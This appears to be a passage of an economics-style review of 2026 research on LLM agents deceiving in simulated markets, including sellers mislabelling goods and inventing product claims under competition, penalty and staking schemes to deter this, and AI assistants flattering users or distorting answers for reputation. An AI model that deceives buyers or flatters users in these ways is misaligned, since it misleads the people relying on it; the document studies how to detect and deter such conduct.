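Bad ratings don't punish a seller whose goods sell anyway. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market where this happened. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. Prices were fixed at $8 for a product advertised as high quality and $3 for one advertised as low quality. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and a low-quality one $2, so a seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality sale and $6 by selling a low-quality product as high quality. Buyers had more money than they could spend, and they bought everything on offer.

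Lei and colleagues point out that these sellers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, because one seller's deception did not reduce the others' earnings, and together they would have earned the most if they had all deceived. The buyers bore the loss, as buyers do when they never discover a deception, even though these buyers discovered it every time.

The sellers were more honest than their incentives would predict. About 46 of 357 sales were deceptive. Each seller earned about $12 a round but could have earned $54 by spending its whole budget on mislabelled goods. GPT-4o was evidently not maximising profit, so we can infer little from this amount of deception about what a more capable or more ruthless seller would do.

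In a second version, sellers could stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and won the stake if it was false. If buyers challenge a share $p$ of false claims, a deceptive sale earns the seller $6-8p$ on average, so honesty pays better when

$$6-8p < 4, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac14.$$

Deceptive sales fell to 14 out of about 462. Unlike reputation, a stake can deter a seller that is about to leave the market and has no future sales to lose. But stakes were optional in this experiment and buyers bought everything, so a seller interested only in profit could have deceived them without a stake and kept the full $6. Stakes would deter such a seller only if buyers avoided claims made without a stake.

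*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan et al., 2026) studies a marketplace that can't check whether a claim is true and receives only customers' complaints. The sellers were Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each model wrote a listing from a partial description of a real product, and Yang and colleagues counted the added claims that the full description didn't support.

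The sellers invented very little when their product differed from their rivals', but much more when several sellers offered the same product. This is more direct evidence than *Moloch's Bargain* provides that competition can make a model deceive. It also fits Thanassoulis's finding that firms with a niche are less prone to misconduct. Telling the models to be honest made little difference. When they were under pressure to win sales, 43 to 93 percent of the claims they added were false, depending on the model and the wording of the instruction.

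Yang and colleagues then designed a penalty that lowers a seller's rating by

$$c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\,D-\tau).$$

Here $D$ is the share of buyers who complain, $r$ is the seller's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and $c$ sets the overall severity. Some satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so the rule ignores complaints up to a threshold $\tau$, which they set at about 7.5 percent. They chose a $\lambda$ of about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest. They reasoned that buyers trust highly rated sellers and notice fewer of their lies, so each complaint against such a seller should count for more.

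This rule didn't reduce honest sellers' sales, while a strong penalty without a threshold reduced them by 9 percent. The rule also protected buyers by reducing the sales of sellers that lied. But the penalty alone hardly made the models lie less, even though lying reduced their sales. They changed only when they received a note, added after their rating had fallen, with instructions to watch their rating and sales and reconsider their recent actions. The note didn't mention honesty. With a lasting reminder, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. Without a lasting reminder, the models started lying again when their ratings recovered.

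Deterrence therefore depends on a seller connecting its lost sales with its own lies. The marketplace can lower the rating, but the company that runs the seller would probably have to add the reminder. The rule also distinguishes liars from honest sellers only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones, which we wouldn't expect with a credence good.

None of these simulations tested the leading models of late 2026; the newest models they used were from early 2026. Gemini, GPT and Claude behaved differently in the price-cutting game, so newer models may also behave differently from older ones.

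### Competition between AI assistants

The companies that make AI assistants also compete for customers. An assistant can mislead its users through sycophancy, telling them what they already believe or want to hear. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, describe how OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic model update in 2025. OpenAI partly blamed giving too much weight to short-term user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This resembles the training loop in *Moloch's Bargain*, because people rewarded answers before they could find out whether the advice was good.

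Users may keep choosing assistants that flatter them. Cheng and Reshidi cite a study by a different Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic models harmed people's judgment but that people still trusted and preferred them. An assistant that tells users they are wrong could then lose them to one that agrees, as a strict emissions inspector loses drivers to a lenient one. Unlike the driver, who knows the inspection report is false and benefits from it, the flattered user is the one being deceived.

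However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that users don't want ever more flattery. Its 1,500 participants faced decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give away. Each said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI assistant. The assistant gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably because it also gave them useful information.

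When Conlon and Schwardmann made the assistant more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy. This counts against a race to the bottom in flattery, at least for decisions of this kind. But people might want more reassurance about a quarrel with a friend than about an investment, and they might respond differently to months of flattery than to one conversation.

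A company might also make its assistant flatter users to protect its reputation for accuracy. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, users know how reliable an assistant is on the tasks its maker advertises, but not on their own question. Suppose a user expects a new shop to make no profit, and the assistant finds evidence pointing to a profit of 100. A reliable assistant might answer 90, while a less reliable one should give its evidence less weight and answer 50. An answer far from what the user expected is therefore a sign of reliability, so a company with a less reliable assistant has reason to make it exaggerate and answer, say, 70.

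This changes if users accept the answers they expect and check the ones that surprise them. Checks hurt the less reliable assistant on average, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. The company can avoid some checks by moving answers towards what the user already believes, such as 40 instead of 50. Cheng and Reshidi show that no pattern of checking makes it best for the company to report the assistant's honest estimate every time.

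Klein and Leffler's boot makers stay honest because every customer soon learns which firm cheated. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, users see only how convincing an answer looks and whatever they choose to check, so the company protects its reputation by distorting the answers. The model assumes users understand the company's policy, so they are not fooled on average, but they do get worse advice. Real users may not know how an assistant's maker has trained it. Cheng and Reshidi don't test the theory on real companies.

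Companies also compete by promising not to exploit their users. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers, and not let them influence what the assistant wrote. In February Anthropic, which makes the rival assistant Claude, promised to keep it free of advertising. Anthropic also ran Super Bowl commercials mocking assistants that interrupt personal advice with a sales pitch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials dishonest, because OpenAI had said it would not advertise that way.

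A labelled advertisement is not deceptive in itself, but a paid recommendation presented as impartial advice is. Anthropic's campaign resembles a firm's attempt to expose its rivals' hidden charges. As Dahremöller's model predicts, the warning came from a company with little to lose by giving it, because Anthropic earned its money from subscriptions and business customers. Its promise not to show advertisements also gives it more to lose if it starts selling them, much as a firm that cheats risks its investment in its brand name. But a promise of impartial advice is much harder to hold a company to, because users could easily see an advertisement in Claude but would struggle to detect a paid recommendation in any assistant's answer.
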